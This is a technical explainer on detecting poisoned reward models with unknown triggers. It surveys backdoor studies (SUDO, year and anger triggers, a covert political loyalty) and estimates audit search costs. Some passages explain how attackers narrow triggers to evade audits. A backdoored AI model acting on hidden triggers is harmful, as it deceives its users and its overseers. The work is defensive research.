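# Auditing reward models for poisoning when the attacker's target is unknown

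## Reward models, poisoning and what the auditor does not know

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people would judge better. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learns from human comparisons between answers, which developers often download from public collections to save money. Anyone who can add or relabel comparisons in such a collection can poison the reward model, influencing which answers it scores highly and therefore what the chatbot writes. An auditor who suspects poisoning has to find out whether the reward model favours some behaviour that an attacker chose, usually without knowing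 what the behaviour is or what triggers it.

### From preference pairs to a chatbot

The unit of training is the preference pair: a prompt *p*, a response that an annotator marked as better ($y_w$, for "win") and one marked as worse ($y_l$, for "lose"). Standard training borrows a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first response wins, and training then minimises

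$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(p,y_w) - r(p,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training pairs. If both responses score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the better one leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13.

This loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the loss, so absolute scores mean little and comparisons across prompts mean even less. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* that the standard objective trains a model to rank responses but never prompts. Even the ranking of responses is unreliable. When they gave reward models two similar-looking prompts with different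 right answers, the models scored the matching response higher in 53.6% of cases, only slightly better than chance, compared with 82.8% for people.

The simplest way to train a language model on these scores is best-of-N. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 32 answers to each prompt, kept the answer with the highest reward score, fine-tuned the language model on the selected answers, and ran this loop three times. A modest but steady scoring advantage for one kind of answer is enough to shift the language model towards it, because the selection step picks that kind repeatedly. With a poisoned reward model, a single round doubled the frequency of the attacker's preferred answers in most of their experiments. The other common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for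 drifting too far from where it started.

### The poisoning condition

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who slips a secret word, SUDO, into harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The attack on the reward model succeeds when two inequalities hold together:

$$r(p, y_w) > r(p, y_l)$$
$$r(p + t, y_w) < r(p + t, y_l)$$

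Here $p+t$ is the prompt with the trigger *t* added, which reverses the normal ranking. An ordinary accuracy test misses the attack because it covers only the first line, where the trigger is absent. With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, a reward model with 7 billion parameters ranked 74.5% of normal test pairs correctly, slightly more than the 73.1% of an unpoisoned one. With the trigger SUDO in the prompt, accuracy was 42.5%, and at 10% poisoning it was 27.2%. Six other strings, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, gave similar results, so knowing what makes a trigger effective gives an auditor little help in guessing which one was used.

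The inequalities describe one pair, and a real poisoned model satisfies them on some share of pairs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that SUDO flipped 92.5% of the pairs that the 10% model released by Rando and Tramèr had ranked correctly. The test data appear to be the same as those behind the 27.2% accuracy with the trigger. If so, pairs that the model ranked correctly both with and without SUDO account for only five or six of those 27 points, and the rest must be pairs that it ranked correctly only with SUDO. So the trigger acts rather like a minus sign in front of the score difference, and Rando and Tramèr's score plots show the same negative correlation growing with the poisoning rate.

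A chatbot trained with a poisoned reward model does not always acquire the backdoor. In the same experiments, the backdoor survived PPO only when about 5% of the data carried it, although about 0.5% was enough to compromise the reward model. An auditor may therefore find poisoning that would never have affected users, and a well-behaved chatbot is poor evidence that its reward model is clean.

### Trigger, entity, behaviour

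The attacker's chosen target has up to three parts: the behaviour to be rewarded, the trigger that activates it, and the entity it concerns. With SUDO, the behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, the trigger is a string, and there is no entity. Auditing would be easier if all targets took this form.

Poisoning attacks don't all have a separate trigger, behaviour and entity. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used questions beginning with "How" as the trigger and longer answers as the behaviour. The attack only swaps existing labels, so it adds no odd string to the data. Baumgärtner and colleagues used no trigger. Whatever the prompt, their poisoned pairs rewarded answers that mentioned an entity such as Coca Cola or Pfizer with a chosen sentiment. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built a collection of roughly 800 poisoned text-generating models. In one family,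 a famous person is both trigger and entity, and the text turns hostile when that person comes up. Another family responds to the inserted phrase "the year is 2027", after training in which "the year is 2026" accompanied normal behaviour. A list of candidate triggers with the wrong year would miss this one, even if only one digit differed.

Some triggers have no fixed wording. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an angry tone, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used the topic of artificial intelligence.

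| Trigger | Entity | Behaviour | Poisoned model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string (SUDO) | none | harmful answers | reward model, then chatbot | Rando and Tramèr |
| Ordinary word ("How") | none | longer answers | reward model, then chatbot | Wang and colleagues |
| Inserted sentence ("the year is 2027") | none | harmful answers, among others | text generator, without preference pairs | Hughes and colleagues |
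| None | company, group or organisation | mention in a chosen sentiment | reward model, then chatbot | Baumgärtner and colleagues |
| Emotional tone (anger) | none | harmful answers to violent requests | chatbot, by DPO | Dutta and colleagues |
| Topic (AI) | AI | negative stance | chatbot, by DPO | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its results still bear on reward models because a DPO-trained model gives each response an implicit score, equal to a constant times the logarithm of the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. Anyone with both models can compute this score and use it to compare two responses, as with a reward model. The inserted-sentence row is less relevant. Its models learned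 from example answers and generate text, so the row shows what a trigger can look like but proves nothing about reward models.

An audit that looks only for triggers would miss a practical attack, because poisoning can also work without one. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think attackers would want a trigger. In its DPO experiments, randomly chosen poisoned pairs with a trigger did more harm than carefully selected pairs without one. But those experiments targeted harmfulness in general, which ordinary training data counteract in many ways. When the target was praise of a soft drink, poisoning 1 to 5% of pairs was enough without a trigger.

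### The reward shift

Suppose the auditor has a candidate *c*, a string that might be the trigger. The natural measurement takes a set of prompts with two responses each, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and asks how far *c* moves the score difference between them:

$$S(c) = \operatorname{mean}\big[r(p+c,y_1) - r(p+c,y_2)\big] - \operatorname{mean}\big[r(p,y_1) - r(p,y_2)\big]$$

This is the reward shift of *c*. Let $y_1$ be an answer that goes along with a harmful request and $y_2$ a refusal. With invented scores for two prompts:

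| Prompt | $y_1$ without *c* | $y_2$ without *c* | Difference | $y_1$ with *c* | $y_2$ with *c* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | | | −1.5 | | | 1.0 |

The shift is 1.0 − (−1.5) = 2.5, and both rankings reverse, which meets the Rando and Tramèr condition. A polite word that added 0.7 to every score in the table would have a shift of zero, as it should, because it does not change which answer wins. A candidate that moved the mean difference from −1.5 to −0.6 would have a shift of 0.9 and might not reverse any ranking. It is still worth examining because it may share a piece with the real trigger.

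The formula depends on the order of the responses, because swapping a pair flips the sign of its movement, as described above. Swapping the two responses for prompt B lowers the shift from 2.5 to 1.0, though the model and the candidate are the same. Over many pairs in random order, the movements of even a perfect trigger would almost cancel out. The auditor therefore has to order each pair so that $y_1$ shows the suspected behaviour, which requires guessing what that behaviour is. Averaging the absolute size of each movement avoids the guess but also counts every harmless disturbance.

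Two of the targets in the earlier table do not fit the formula as written. Adding "How" to the end of a prompt does not produce a question that begins with "How", so for that target the auditor needs rephrased questions in place of $p+c$. The other target has no trigger to add, so the auditor must compare a response that mentions the entity with one that doesn't. Baumgärtner and colleagues did this on two datasets, comparing answers that mention the entity positively with the answers people had originally preferred. Reward models poisoned through the first dataset scored the answer with the mention higher in 95.2% of cases, against 30.5% for the clean model. On the second dataset, the figures were 91.2% and 62.1%. Whether a rate is suspicious therefore depends on the clean model's rate, which the auditor may not know.

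### What the auditor has to work with

At minimum, an auditor can submit prompts and responses and read the scores, which is enough to compute reward shifts. With access to the weights, the auditor can also compute gradients, which show how the score difference would change if each word of the input changed slightly, and use them to direct a search.

Access to the training data gives an auditor only limited help in finding poisoned examples. Harmful prompts are expected in an RLHF dataset, because it is collected to teach the model to refuse them. *Best-of-Venom* reports that its poisoned answers closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning, and describes them as hard to detect. Wang and colleagues tested an obvious filter on the version of their attack without a trigger. They dropped the 5% of training examples with the highest loss and retrained. The share of prompts on which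 the chatbot wrote a longer answer than its clean counterpart fell only from 73.1% to 65.3%, and harmful answers became somewhat more common.

A clean reference model would help most. In the SUDO experiments, an unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked 73.1% of pairs correctly without the trigger string and 73.3% with it. An auditor who could compare that with the poisoned model's drop would have a strong case that the model was poisoned. Hughes and colleagues regard such a reference as unrealistic. Their defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data, a clean model or the trigger, and doesn't know whether the model was poisoned. An auditor who doesn't know the attacker's target also doesn't know which behaviour to worry about. If that auditor finds nothing, the model may still be poisoned, because the auditor may have looked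 in the wrong place.

Reward models take little compute to probe, because each score needs only one forward pass, a single run of the network over existing text. Testing a candidate on 100 prompts with two responses each takes 200 passes, plus another 200 without the candidate for a baseline that can be reused for every later candidate. A text generator writing 200-token answers to the same 100 prompts needs 20,000 steps, and the steps within each answer must run in sequence. A person or another model then has to judge the answers, and random sampling adds noise. Reward scores have almost no noise, so small shifts are measurable.

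A poisoned reward model's output gives an auditor less information than a poisoned classifier's or text generator's. A poisoned classifier assigns triggered inputs to one of its classes, and the auditor can check each class. A poisoned text generator, once triggered, writes out the attacker's behaviour. A poisoned reward model only returns a different score, such as 0.9 instead of −1.2. It never produces the response it would reward, so the auditor has to supply that response, and even a large change in score does not show that someone planted it.

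Large changes in a reward model's preferences are common even without known poisoning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open reward model, on pairs it had ranked correctly. Paraphrasing the responses reversed 41.0% of the rankings, and appending a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one reversed 36.0%. These tests were designed to cause reversals, with the model's gradients guiding the paraphrasing for up to 15 rounds. They also altered the responses, whereas SUDO appears in the prompt that both responses share. Adding a candidate trigger only to the prompt is a fairer test, but a reversal would still be ambiguous because ordinary additions such as "Answer in one sentence" should also reverse some rankings.

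In the "How" attack, the poisoned reward model gave the longer response the higher score in 64.8% of test pairs whose question contained the trigger, and in 44.3% of the others. The clean model of Wang and colleagues did so in only 32.9% of the "How" pairs and 43.6% of the rest, which rules out the explanation that "How" questions simply call for longer answers. An auditor without the clean model could plausibly explain the twenty-point gap that way, since people tend to want the steps spelled out.

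## How many probes a complete search would need

An auditor who knows nothing about the target could find it by trying every possibility and looking for a large reward shift. Short strings and names can be counted, and a full search of them would take anywhere from a few seconds to several times the age of the universe. Topics, styles and situations have no agreed list, so nobody can count them. These totals overstate the difficulty because a poisoned model often reacts to many inputs that never appeared in the poisoned data, and the auditor needs to try only one of them.

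### Strings

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^k$ different strings of *k* tokens. At 10,000 candidates a second, testing them all would take:

| Trigger length | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 3 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 28 hours |
| 3 tokens | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 104 years |
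| 4 tokens | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 million years |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10¹¹ years |

A rate of 10,000 candidates a second is optimistic. The smallest possible screen takes one prompt with two responses and checks whether the candidate reverses their ranking. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests a known trigger this way. Each candidate then needs two scores, so the rate requires 20,000 forward passes a second. By a rough estimate, a reward model with 7 billion parameters would need dozens of data-centre chips to sustain this. Using 100 prompts per candidate, as in the earlier example, would make every time in the table 100 times longer. A sensible auditor would screen with one prompt and save the fuller test for candidates that pass.

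A computer 1,000 times as fast would test every three-token string in 38 days but would still need 3,300 years for four tokens. Many recent models have larger vocabularies, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would raise the number of five-token strings to 7.6 × 10²⁵. The auditor also has to choose where in the prompt to insert the string, and each run tests only one suspected behaviour.

Attackers don't pick tokens at random, which helps the auditor a little. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses the trigger "Quartz ledger:" in its worked example, which is two dictionary words and a colon. A list of 50,000 English words yields 2.5 billion two-word phrases, which would take about three days to test at the same rate. Longer phrases are again too numerous to test unless the auditor can guess which ones an attacker would choose.

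In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data so that a chatbot trained on it by DPO would mention a chosen entity when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. When the entity was Tesla, the out-of-place phrase "energy saving mode" raised the share of Llama-3-8b's answers that mentioned Tesla by 94 percentage points, while the ordinary question "What do you think?" raised it by only 6. But when the entity was Trump, the same question produced a rise of 86 points on the same model. An auditor could reasonably search odd phrases first, but these results don't justify leaving out ordinary ones.

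### Names and behaviours

A target that consists of an entity and a behaviour, with no separate trigger, is much easier to count. Suppose the auditor has a million names and 20 behaviours to worry about, such as praise or hostility, and tests each combination on 50 prompts with two responses each:

$$10^6 \times 20 \times 50 \times 2 = 2 \times 10^9 \text{ scores}$$

At 20,000 scores a second, this takes 28 hours, the same as the two-token strings. The auditor would only have to write 2,000 templates with a blank for the name, rather than all two billion responses. So the search is large, but an organisation that trains its own models could run it.

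The sweep also partly substitutes for a clean reference model. If the reward model favours praise of one company far more than praise of the other 999,999 names, that company stands out without any outside comparison. It is harder to decide how large a gap should count as suspicious. There are 20 million combinations of name and behaviour, and if their shifts followed a normal distribution, about one would lie more than 5.3 standard deviations above the mean by chance. Real reward models presumably have larger outliers even without poisoning, because people's opinions of famous names vary widely and preference data reflect those opinions.

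Both the million and the 20 are assumptions. A list of a million names would cover most public figures and large companies but could easily leave out a private individual or a small supplier. The two billion scores also would not cover any behaviour that the auditor had not thought of.

If the entity also has a separate trigger, the problem is bigger because the counts multiply. Adding one unknown token from the 32,000 to the sweep over names requires 6.4 × 10¹³ scores, which would take about a century. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built chatbots with a target of this kind. The chatbots encouraged violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already showed extreme views that would help him. An auditor could test every pairing of politician and condition, but they judge this "computationally prohibitive" even for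 a moderately broad search, since each pairing might take 20 simulated conversations. Testing a pairing on a reward model takes far less computation because it requires only scores, but the number of pairings is the same.

### Topics, styles and situations

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates syntactic triggers, which depend on particular tokens, from semantic ones, which depend on what the input is about. With a semantic trigger, any input on the attacker's topic sets off the behaviour. It's hard to say how many topics there are, because an attacker may choose any level of detail, such as artificial intelligence, AI regulation, or AI regulation in Brazil, or combine a topic with something else.

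The number of probes a complete search would need depends on how someone chooses to categorize the possible inputs. Dutta and colleagues, who used anger as the trigger, generated their angry sentences from seven topics, 20 scenarios per topic and 960 combinations of style, including dialect, profanity and sarcasm. This gives 134,400 kinds of angry sentence. They considered many of them implausible and kept only 71 of the style combinations. If they had written 30 scenarios per topic, the total would have been 201,600, even though the trigger would have been the same.

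An auditor could write a list of 1,000 yes-or-no features of a prompt (is it angry, is it about medicine, does it mention a deadline) and test every combination of three. That is 166 million combinations, which is manageable. But the attacker hasn't seen the list and has no reason to choose a condition built from its features. Lamerton and Roger, for example, used the condition of a user whose extreme views would benefit a particular politician if acted on. Someone who had never heard of their experiment would probably not put that on the list.

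Some poisoning has no separate trigger to insert, because every ordinary request for a particular task activates it. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) applied a published method for reconstructing triggers to 18 models poisoned this way, and the method flagged none of them. On a released model with an explicit trigger, the same method produced the true trigger in 288 of 510 attempts. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's awareness of its situation, and they leave open how to recover a trigger that doesn't fit into a few tokens.

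### The chance of a hit

So far the counts assume that exactly one candidate works. Suppose instead that *m* of the *N* candidates set off the same behaviour. A random probe misses with probability $1 - m/N$, and *n* independent probes all miss with that probability raised to the power *n*. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^n \approx 1 - e^{-nm/N}$$

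For a million candidates:

| Working candidates (*m*) | Chance of a hit with 10,000 probes | Probes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3 million |
| 10 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 300 |

The formula allows the auditor to draw the same candidate more than once, which is why the number in the top row is as high as 3 million. An auditor who never repeats a candidate needs 950,000. The difference is negligible from *m* = 100 onwards.

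For random probing, only the share $m/N$ of strings that trigger the behaviour matters. If one in every thousand five-token strings triggered it, 3,000 random strings would probably include one that did, even though a complete search would take billions of years. The same reasoning works for topics and styles, where $N$ has no definite value. There, $m/N$ becomes the probability $p$ that a prompt drawn from the auditor's source activates the backdoor.

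*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured something close to *p* for language models that had been poisoned to leak data through their software tools. Models with a one-word trigger showed this behaviour on about 1% of 5,000 general-purpose queries, and models with a five-word trigger on about 0.1%. For a 95% chance of seeing a leak, an auditor who could recognise one would need to send about 300 such queries in the first case and 3,000 in the second, both far fewer than the counts above.

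These rates don't transfer directly to a reward model, because the auditor has to supply the responses. An auditor who suspects 20 behaviours has to score 20 pairs of responses for each prompt. If the attacker's behaviour is not among the 20, *p* is zero however many prompts the auditor tries.

### How far a backdoor spreads

Several experiments tested poisoned models on triggers absent from the poisoned data. None measured a poisoned reward model's scores, so the closest available evidence comes from the two that used preference pairs.

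Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to every prompt in a preference dataset. Poisoned pairs, 3% of the total, carried the year 2024 or 2025, and clean pairs carried 2022 or 2023. The poisoning was meant to make answers less helpful. After DPO training, they tested the chatbots on all four years and on four new ones, and had a public reward model score the answers for helpfulness:

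| Year in the prompt | In training | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2021 | no | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2022 | clean | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| 2023 | clean | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| 2024 | poisoned | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| 2025 | poisoned | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| 2026 | no | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | no | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The chatbots seem to have learned a rule, roughly "after 2023", rather than two separate strings. An auditor who tried 2027 would have found the backdoor without guessing 2024. When the same experiment targeted truthfulness, the unseen years lowered Llama-3-8b's score to about 53, compared with 62 and 58 for the poisoned years.

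Version numbers gave a similar but weaker result. Fu and colleagues poisoned versions 1.1 and 1.2 and then tested 1.3 and 1.4. On Qwen-1.5-14b, the unseen versions reduced helpfulness as much as the poisoned ones did, while on Llama-3-8b the drop was about two-thirds as large. Years and version numbers are a favourable case because they come in order, so the pattern has an obvious next value, unlike rare strings such as SUDO.

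Angry sentences also have no natural order, and a trigger trained on some of them also works with others. Dutta and colleagues poisoned 10% of the preference data with 2,000 different angry sentences, then attached new angry sentences to violent requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers in 85.6% of cases, about the same as with the training sentences (86.1%). The rate was also about the same on new topics (86.9%).

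The proper baseline is the model poisoned with SUDO, a trigger unrelated to anger. It gave harmful answers to 51.2% of the violent requests with new angry sentences, so the anger backdoor accounts for about 34 percentage points. That is still a large effect for sentences the model had never seen, and it means the 134,400 kinds of angry sentence count as roughly one candidate. An auditor who thought of anger would need to try only a few angry sentences, paired with the right kind of request.

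The spread depended on how varied the poisoned data were. When Dutta and colleagues used a single angry sentence, chosen at random, new angry sentences produced harmful answers in 53.3% of cases, hardly more than in the SUDO model. When they used a sentence typical of many others, the figure was 66.1%. They also ran the attack through PPO, which trains a separate reward model. On Llama-3.2-3B, new angry sentences then produced harmful answers 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.4% for SUDO. Dutta and colleagues measured only the final chatbot, so it's unclear whether the reward model treated all anger alike or the chatbot could have done the generalising itself.

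Triggers based on names also spread to related names. In one of the model families built by Hughes and colleagues, any of several phrases for Joe Biden triggered answers to harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama had attack success rates of up to 97%, although the poisoned data contained neither. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised to prominent US politicians. Random tokens also performed well on this model's refusal task, with a median success rate of 53%, but the other presidents' names worked far better than a typical token.

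### Narrowing the trigger

The poisoned data in the Biden experiment included harmful requests with and without a Biden phrase. Apparently none of these requests named another politician and received a refusal, so nothing in training penalised the model for treating Trump and Obama like Biden. Lamerton and Roger tested what happens when an attacker adds such examples. Most of their models also trained on conversations in which a user with equally extreme views supported someone else and the chatbot refused to help. One model with 7 billion parameters trained without these negative examples.

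They report selectivity, the share of conversations about the wrong politician in which the loyal behaviour did *not* appear. It was 81% for the model trained without negative examples and 99 to 100% for all the others, including three whose poisoned conversations made up between 3% and 12.5% of the training data. The 81% may be too low. Lamerton and Roger checked the automatic judge by hand and found that it had over-reported the behaviour in this category. They suggest that the behaviour appeared in closer to 13% of these conversations than 19%.

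Even the 19 were unevenly distributed. The behaviour appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician and in none of 11 about another, and it appeared most often for politicians who resembled the intended one. These samples are small, so the rates are uncertain, but the pattern agrees with the Biden result. The model without negative examples also encouraged the user when the condition was not met, in 39% of conversations where the user's extreme views were directed against the politician.

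Suppose the auditor already knows to pose as an extremist and tries conversations about other politicians at random. If the behaviour spreads to 13 to 19% of these conversations, the formula gives 15 to 22 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. At 1%, the auditor needs about 300. For the 7-billion-parameter model with negative examples, the observed rate was 0 in 100. The true rate could be as high as about 4%, or so low that the auditor would have to name the right politician to see the behaviour.

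The attacker gained precision with little loss of effectiveness. The model trained without negative examples activated in 77% of the intended conversations, and the model trained with them activated in 69.5%, a difference that could partly be chance.

Negative examples make the search even harder when the trigger has several parts, because they can remove the clues that would let an auditor find it one part at a time. If each correct token raised the reward shift a little, the auditor could try all 32,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best, and move on to the next. Finding a five-token trigger this way would take 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 probes, or 16 seconds at the rate used above. If only the complete trigger has any effect, the auditor again has 3.4 × 10²² candidates to search.

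Attackers have built triggers of the second kind. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack on text classifiers that is designed to work only when every trigger word is present. The attack's training data include correctly labelled examples that contain all the words but one. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) scattered the parts of a trigger across different sections of the prompt. Without negative examples, incomplete triggers set off the behaviour very often in almost every arrangement tested. Adding some negative examples was not enough to prevent this, and the attack needed a wider selection.

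So narrowing a backdoor takes effort, and it may leave traces. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used a bandana as the trigger for image classifiers that identify people, and found that similar objects also activated the backdoor. Retraining with correctly labelled photographs of five other bandanas removed most of these false activations, but not all. Lamerton and Roger saw a backdoor narrow gradually in a comparison model whose trigger was a fixed sentence. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, but soon afterwards up to 21% of inputs without the trigger also set it off. That share fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples.

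Such traces could be easier to detect in a reward model than in these systems, because the auditor could measure a 0.1 increase in the score difference caused by a near miss, even if it reversed no ranking. It is less clear whether the auditor could distinguish that increase from the ordinary effect of adding a few words to a prompt, especially if the attacker trained the model not to respond to near misses.

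### When a coarse grid works

If backdoors spread to related triggers, the auditor can test one representative of each group. A million names might fall into 5,000 groups of about 200, sorted by country, occupation and political leaning. Testing one name from each group against the 20 behaviours requires 10 million scores, which takes a little over eight minutes at 20,000 a second. The same approach works for styles, with one angry prompt, one formal and one sarcastic, and for dates, with perhaps one per decade. It would have found the year backdoor and the anger backdoor, and very likely the Biden one.

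A grid of probes can find the backdoor only if the backdoor's effect extends at least as far as the gap between neighbouring probes, and the auditor pairs each probe with responses that show the targeted behaviour. The attacker controls the first condition, because adding negative examples about similar politicians could confine the behaviour to one name. A grid of 5,000 names out of a million would then have a 0.5% chance of including that name. In a preference dataset, each negative example is a normal, correctly labelled pair, so a filter that looks for mislabelled pairs should not remove it.

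An auditor can make evasion harder by keeping the grid secret or drawing it at random for each audit. If the attacker knows which names the auditor will test, a handful of negative examples for those names might be enough to evade the audit. Otherwise the attacker has to narrow the trigger in every direction, which takes more data and, judging by the bandanas, may not fully succeed. The auditor can't tell from a clean result whether the attacker narrowed the trigger, so that result is evidence against a broad backdoor but only very weak evidence against a narrow one.

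## Experiments that test a list of candidates

Several research groups have tested lists of candidates, ranging from every token in a vocabulary to 141 types of task. The groups that searched reward models used public ones with no known poisoning, so their results show what an auditor would find in a model that probably isn't poisoned. Others searched for planted behaviour, but in language models that write text rather than in reward models.

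### Every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them ranked in the top 20 on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six on Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000. One question therefore required about 1.8 million scores. All the answers share a prompt, so their scores can be compared to give a complete ranking of one-token answers.

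The two smallest models came from the same developer, but the Gemma one ranked variants of "love" highest, while the Llama one preferred "freedom". More worryingly, the Llama model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, below "jihadists" and just above a fragment of computer code, and the Gemma model put "blacks" near the bottom, among words for violent crimes. Christian and colleagues also had the ten models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that website visitors had ranked by voting. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

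Nobody is likely to have planted the models' penalty for mentioning these groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that preference data often mention the groups in responses that annotators rejected as harmful, so the models learned to penalise the mention itself. They can't confirm this because developers document their training data poorly. An auditor searching for planted hostility towards a group would still get a strong positive result on these models.

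Asking the opposite question helps the auditor understand a little more about what the model has learned. In a search on the small Gemma model, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers both to "the greatest thing ever" and to "the worst thing ever". A model that had learned to associate a group with bad things should give that group's name a high score on the second question. Low scores on both suggest that the model penalises any mention of the group. That could still be poisoning, since an attacker may want a chatbot to avoid a subject.

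Christian and colleagues limited their complete search to one-token answers because there are too many longer ones. Gemma's vocabulary allows 66 billion two-token answers, and scoring them all for one question and one model would take 38 days at 20,000 a second. For longer answers they used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that starts from a placeholder string and repeatedly uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens likely to raise or lower the score. On the small Gemma model, GCG found a three-token answer, the word "LIFE" with some formatting marks, that scored 9.4, while the best single token scored about 4.6. So even a complete ranking of single tokens doesn't show how high a slightly longer answer can score.

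The ten models also disagreed with each other a good deal. On the website's items, the average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, which means they put roughly 22% of item pairs in opposite orders. An auditor who used one public reward model as the clean reference for another would find thousands of differences unrelated to poisoning.

Reward models disagree partly because developers build them on different language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, ran the same search on the same ten models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then looked up the ranks of words from two lists that psychologists use to measure values. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based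 models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions.

The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data. An auditor could therefore search the preference data for the cause of a strange preference and find nothing, because the preference came from the base model.

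The 2026 study also includes a small test with a planted preference. The researchers fine-tuned a Gemma language model to favour ten words about authority, then compared several measures for picking out those words from the change in the model's probabilities. The best one was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where *p* and *q* are a token's probabilities under the two models being compared. A token that rises from 1% to 20% gets 0.31. One that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets almost nothing, although its probability grew a thousandfold, because neither model would ever write it. This needs a model from before the change, and it needs probabilities, which a reward model doesn't produce. It would suit a chatbot trained by DPO, provided the auditor also has the starting model.

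### A list with the planted trigger on it

Hughes and colleagues knew what they had planted in their roughly 800 models, so they could check whether a search found it. They used six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and planted four behaviours: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and hostility towards one person. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data in most models and 1% or 5% in the others. For each configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

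Their simplest search tested about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, plus the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. A reward model would need to produce 7.2 million scores, two for each modified prompt, which would take six minutes at 20,000 a second.

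The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 reported cases and in the top three in 17. A trigger for answering harmful requests worked 97% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, and one worked 87% of the time on OLMo-3-7B. Both ranked first. The look-up failed in some cases because the poisoning had barely worked. The strongest trigger for a negative tone succeeded on only 5% of prompts on OLMo-3-7B and 8% on Llama-3.3-70B.

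Other failures came from ordinary tokens that had the same effect as the trigger. When Qwen3-4B labeled prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank on that task is uninformative. The trigger ranked 23rd on OLMo-3-7B's version of this task and 345th on Qwen3-4B's refusal task. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have had to investigate 344 false leads before reaching it on the refusal task, even though 345th is in the top 1.5% of the list.

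A real auditor would do worse because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list themselves. A random draw of 24,000 tokens from Llama 3's 128,000 would include a given one-token trigger about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would cover every one-token trigger, but it would take about five times as many tests and would not cover a phrase such as "the year is 2027". An auditor who didn't know the trigger's position would also have to repeat the search at the start of the prompt, at the end and at places in between.

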